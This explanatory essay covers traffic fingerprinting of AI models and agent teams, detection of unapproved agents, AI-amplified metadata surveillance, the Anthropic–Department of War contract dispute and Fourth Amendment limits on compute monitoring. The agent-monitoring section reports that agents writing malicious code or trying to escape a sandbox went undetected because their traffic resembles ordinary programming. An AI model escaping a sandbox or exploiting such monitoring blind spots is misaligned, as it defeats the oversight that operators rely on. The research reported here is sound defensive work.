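Fingerprinting means recognising a website, model or task by matching its encrypted traffic to patterns recorded earlier. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a large collection of traffic for testing it in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026). They put 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. They also recorded teams of two to five AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task using tools. The paper gives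 the number of these team runs as 2,838 in the abstract and 3,970 in the body. The accuracy figures also differ, and are higher in the abstract.

| What the observer infers | Options | Chance | Accuracy in the abstract | Accuracy in the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model replied | 10 | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Category of prompt | 6 | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Task of a team of agents | 10 | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85–86% |

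Models differ in speed and in how they divide text into tokens, and the serving software sends the text in characteristic bursts. Statistics about these bursts alone identified the model almost as well as all the measurements together. Part of this accuracy may be due to the particular set-up. Each model's smallest burst was nearly constant in size, with eight different sizes among the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that this burst could come from a fixed record sent by the serving software. A provider could presumably remove this clue by changing the format.

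A classifier can infer the category of a prompt from the length and pace of the encrypted reply. It most often confused code with mathematics, since both tend to produce long step-by-step answers. For teams of AI agents, one agent's traffic was enough to identify the team's task in 67 to 78 percent of cases, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy fell to 52 percent when the classifier was trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams without one, or the reverse.

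All these results assume a closed world, in which every recording comes from one of the listed models, categories or tasks and the classifier only has to choose among them. Real traffic includes much that is on no list, and such a classifier would still assign it to one of its ten options. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to the false-alarm rate. Whisper Leak came closer to real conditions because it tested one topic against thousands of varied questions. When Pouryousef and colleagues doubled the list to 20 models, accuracy stayed at 92 percent, but an observer would still need to have recorded every model in advance.

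The models were also small, with roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, and ran on the researchers' own server. All the agents used the same 3-billion-parameter model, and the researchers recorded the agents' traffic inside the machine. A commercial service adds internet delays and varying load, and may batch or pad its replies. The benchmark shows that the patterns exist, but not how detectable they remain on the major commercial services.

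### Monitoring AI agents inside an organisation

Employers have a legitimate use for the same methods. Staff increasingly run AI agents that their IT department never approved, and an employer may want to detect those agents without reading anyone's messages.

Behaviour alone does not reliably show whether a program is an AI agent. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) point out that both agents and ordinary software installers hold a connection to a remote service and run commands. They built "behavioural twins", copies of an agent that connected to a service without AI, and two behaviour-based rules flagged every one. Their own detector runs on the employee's computer and also checks which service a program contacts. In tests on a single workstation, it flagged none of the twins and found all 12 agents in most runs.

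Monitoring only the company network would miss more than an hourly scan of the computers does, because the network does not show which program opened a connection, and a model running on a laptop sends no traffic to a provider. The scan can still miss an agent that connects only occasionally, since the name of the service can disappear from the computer's records within one to five minutes. In tests, about one scan in three caught such an agent.

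Once an organisation knows that an agent is running, it may want to check what the agent is doing. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a dataset for this purpose, containing the traffic of 3,114 agent runs on 20 tasks, three of which involved cyberattacks or other misuse. It tested 13 existing methods of traffic analysis on 209 runs. All 13 were at least 90 percent accurate, but a program that labelled every run harmless would be too, because only 20 of the runs were malicious. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the malicious runs.

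One of the better methods, originally designed to recognise websites, detected 17 of the 20 malicious runs and raised two false alarms among 189 harmless ones. At those rates, if one run in 1,000 were malicious, about 7 percent of the runs it flagged would be malicious. An organisation could therefore use it to choose which runs to investigate, but not as grounds for accusing anyone.

Detection depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly every agent that was attacking a website, because scanning and probing a site produces distinctive traffic. They caught none of the agents that were writing malicious code or trying to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs. Li and colleagues explain that this traffic closely resembles that of ordinary programming, because the malicious part is in the code, which the encryption hides.

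## What AI adds to surveillance based on metadata

A government can watch people through metadata without intercepting their internet traffic. Phone companies, banks and apps already keep records of whom people call, what they buy and where they go. Well before today's AI models existed, researchers showed how much these records reveal.

### What records reveal without advanced AI

For *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell collected phone logs from more than 800 volunteers, who installed an app that copied them. The logs held the numbers, times and lengths of over 250,000 calls and the metadata of 1.2 million text messages, but not their content. One volunteer had been in contact with a cardiologist, a drugstore and a hotline for a heart-monitoring device, so the researchers concluded that this person probably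 had an irregular heartbeat.

Mayer and his co-authors also estimated that a two-hop search could reach about 25,000 people. US rules at the time let intelligence analysts start from one phone number, take in everyone in contact with it, and then take in everyone in contact with those people. The government had earlier allowed three hops but cut the number so that searches would catch fewer people, according to Stanford News (2016). In an extract on Boing Boing (2016), Mayer and his co-authors call their dataset small and unrepresentative and their machine learning "relatively rudimentary". They add that the obstacle to a larger study was getting the data, not processing it.

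People are even easier to single out from location records. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues analysed 15 months of phone locations for 1.5 million people, recorded by the hour and by the nearest antenna. For 95 percent of people, four points picked at random from their record were enough to distinguish it from everyone else's. Making the data coarser did little to prevent this, because uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Records ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

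De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, in *Unique in the shopping mall*, found similar results in three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people, where four purchases singled out 90 percent. Larger populations offer only slight protection. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* extrapolates from about a million people to 20 million, and estimates that four location points would single out at least 73 percent and five at least 90 percent.

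A unique trace has no name attached, so an analyst has to learn from other sources where the person was on those four occasions, perhaps from a home address and a few dated photographs. An ordinary database search can then find the trace.

### The argument that AI amplifies this

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, argues that AI greatly increases the danger. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writes that powerful AI can turn scattered, harmless-looking data into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. The argument has three premises:

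1. Detailed records of most people exist, and a government can collect or buy them.
2. Until now, the labour of analysts has limited how many people a government could study closely.
3. AI can link and summarise the records of everyone at low cost.

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least in the US. Data brokers sell personal records that anyone can buy, which officials call commercially available information. Amodei notes that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged the privacy concerns. But these records can have gaps and errors, and a broker may hold a lot of data on one person and almost none on another.

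The second premise is only partly right. David Bader, a computer scientist, told The Hill in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical. But computers have long been able to sort records that all have the same fields. De Montjoye's group compared the movements of 1.5 million people in 2013, and Mayer's group said computing was not their obstacle. The slow part was interpreting the records, such as working out what a series of calls to a clinic means, or whether two accounts under different names belong to one person.

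AI has made identifying the person behind a pseudonym much easier. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that used language models to pick out identifying details from pseudonymous writing, search for similar profiles elsewhere, and reason about which candidate was the same person. In its best result, the system found 68 percent of the true matches at 90 percent precision. The best method without language models found almost none at that precision.

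This is strong evidence that AI can link people across messy sources, but only indirect evidence about location or purchase records, because the system worked on text. At 90 percent precision, one match in ten is wrong, so a government that profiled a whole population this way would add strangers' records to many people's profiles.

It is hard to say how far agencies already do this. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, finds that agencies "appear" to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the AI can "likely" map relationships and predict movements. The findings are cautious because the agencies work in secret, so the researchers had to rely on leaks, procurement requests and public statements. In 2024, the heads of the CIA and MI6 said that their agencies used AI to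 summarise and to find key information in large amounts of data, but they did not say whose data it was.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A contract dispute provides the clearest public evidence of what a government wants from AI. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, began using Claude in 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

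The same day, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He added that the department wanted to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", but AP reported that he gave no details.

Press reports suggest that the talks over surveillance stalled over commercial data. The Decoder relays a *New York Times* report that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, pushed for permission to collect and process such data, including locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, it wanted a binding promise that the department would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data. Amodei wrote in a memo, reported by Dataconomy, that the department would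 have accepted Anthropic's terms if the company had deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". This memo seems to be the leaked post whose tone Amodei apologised for in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). He said there that the post did not reflect his considered views, so it is weaker evidence than a formal statement.

Parnell's denial and these reports can both be true. If "mass surveillance" means only surveillance that is already illegal, then analysing legally bought records does not count, and a promise to obey the law does not rule out such analysis. Anthropic was asking for a limit stricter than the law.

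The department's main argument was about who should set such limits. Common Dreams quotes Parnell as saying that Anthropic's conditions could jeopardise critical military operations. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. This is a serious point, since Anthropic is not an elected body. Amodei replied that the company had never objected to a particular operation, that the department was free to choose another supplier, and that Anthropic would help with the transition.

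The department chose another supplier and also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on the department's work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

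Meanwhile, OpenAI signed a deal with the department. According to the newsletter Memorandum, OpenAI later amended the deal to say that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the amendment covers purchased data. If so, the department accepted a limit from OpenAI close to the one it had reportedly refused from Anthropic. This suggests the department's dispute with Anthropic was about more than data, although the word "intentionally" may leave the department more room than Anthropic's wording would have.

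Hegseth made the designations under two different laws, and the courts have split over them. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the decision reasonable, partly because an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Both cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so they don't settle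 what it may do with data it buys.

### Objections to the amplification argument

Parnell's remark that mass surveillance is illegal suggests the objection that existing law already forbids the worst uses. It forbids some, such as listening to Americans' calls without a warrant, but it allows the practice Amodei complains about. A better objection is that Congress should close this gap, since a contract binds only one company and a rival may agree to what that company refused. Amodei also says the law has not caught up with AI, so the two sides disagree mainly about what a supplier should do until it does.

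Another objection is that searching a whole population for rare targets produces mostly false alarms. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* argues that such limits reduce the security benefit of mass surveillance. Suppose one in 100,000 people in a population of 330 million is a target, and a test catches 99 percent of targets with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. It would flag about 3,270 targets and 330,000 innocent people, so about 1 percent of the people flagged would be targets.

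AI weakens this objection somewhat. Human analysts could hardly study 333,000 files, but a language model could read them all and discard the obvious mistakes, provided it did not repeat the first test's errors. More importantly, the objection does not apply to every kind of surveillance. An official who wants a file on a particular journalist already knows whom to target, and one who wants a list of everyone at a demonstration is not looking for anything rare. A test with low precision can also still harm the innocent people it flags.

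Focusing on metadata at all may also be a mistake, because AI has made content easier to analyse too. Lermen and colleagues identified people from their own words. Privacy International describes a reported US programme that used AI to review the content of student visa holders' social media accounts.

However, a government still has to obtain the content, and encryption and warrant requirements protect private messages much better than they protect records held by companies. The Decoder cites a report in *The Atlantic* that the commercial data in the Anthropic dispute included search histories and questions to chatbots, which reveal what a person was thinking about as directly as a letter would. Whether a government can obtain material without a warrant therefore matters more for surveillance with AI than whether the material counts as metadata.

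### How US law separates metadata from content

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to open someone's letters or listen to their calls, but records about communications have less protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police asked a phone company to record the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because callers voluntarily give those numbers to the company. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) explains that courts have since treated internet addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails likewise, while a federal appeals court has protected what the emails say.

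*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone locations from his phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, which gave some metadata constitutional protection. It reasoned that people cannot realistically avoid carrying a phone, and that the phone transmits its location without the user doing anything. It also stressed how much such records reveal.

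*Carpenter* was about records that the government had forced companies to hand over, and it did not address buying them. An agency that would need a warrant to demand months of someone's locations from a phone company may be able to buy similar records, gathered by apps, from a broker. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warned in July that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool it could use against Americans.

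### Applying the same line to AI computing

The weak protection of business records worries critics of surveillance, but it makes AI chips easier to monitor. Lu asks what the US government could require cloud providers to disclose about customers who train AI models. She starts with a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required providers to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, and to give those customers' names, addresses and means of payment.

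Her argument has three steps. First, the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, but a company that searches on the government's behalf counts as part of it. Courts have held that Google was not acting for the government when it chose to scan for images of child abuse, even though the law required it to report any it found. By analogy, a provider could report training runs it already knew about, but a duty to search customers' data would probably make it a government agent.

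Second, customers can reasonably expect privacy for data they encrypt, especially where the provider designed its service so that it can't read the data. This is contested. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a text is like translating it into another language, which has never created a constitutional right. Lu sides with those who compare encryption to a lock, and thinks the Supreme Court's later decisions on phones support them.

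Third, the third-party doctrine still covers transactional records. Lu concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect usage logs or records of how much computing power a customer bought, but does protect encrypted content. She draws a similar line under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The government can probably require a provider to report when a training run took place and how much computing power it used, because these are plain facts. Requiring the provider to judge whether a model might be dangerous is more doubtful, and Lu argues that forcing it to write decryption software would be unconstitutional.

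By this reasoning, the billing and usage records that Heim and colleagues proposed using are probably permitted. So are the readings that providers already take from their chips to manage performance, as long as the provider, not the customer, controls them.

Power readings are harder to classify. A data centre's monthly electricity total resembles a phone company's list of dialled numbers, because the supplier needs it for billing. But the meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated takes 20 readings a second, far more than billing requires, to reveal what the chips are doing. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal camera at a house. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that a city's collection of electricity readings from homes every 15 minutes was also a search, though a reasonable one. Both decisions relied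 heavily on the special protection of the home, so a data centre's operator would have a weaker claim.

Where the government puts the meter could matter as much legally as what the meter records. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search because they had physically attached a tracking device to a car. Clamping a probe to a company's power cable without permission looks similar. A meter outside the building, or one that the operator accepts as a condition of a licence, would be easier to defend.

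The legal position changes again once a monitor raises an alarm, because the natural next step is to look at the customer's code and data. Appeals courts disagree about the comparable situation in child-abuse cases, where software flags a file and the police open it before any employee has looked at it. Two have held that opening the file goes beyond the company's own search. Two others sided with the police, relying on how reliably the software recognised known images. A power alarm is much less specific and doesn't identify a file, so the government would probably need a warrant or the customer's consent to search the code and data.
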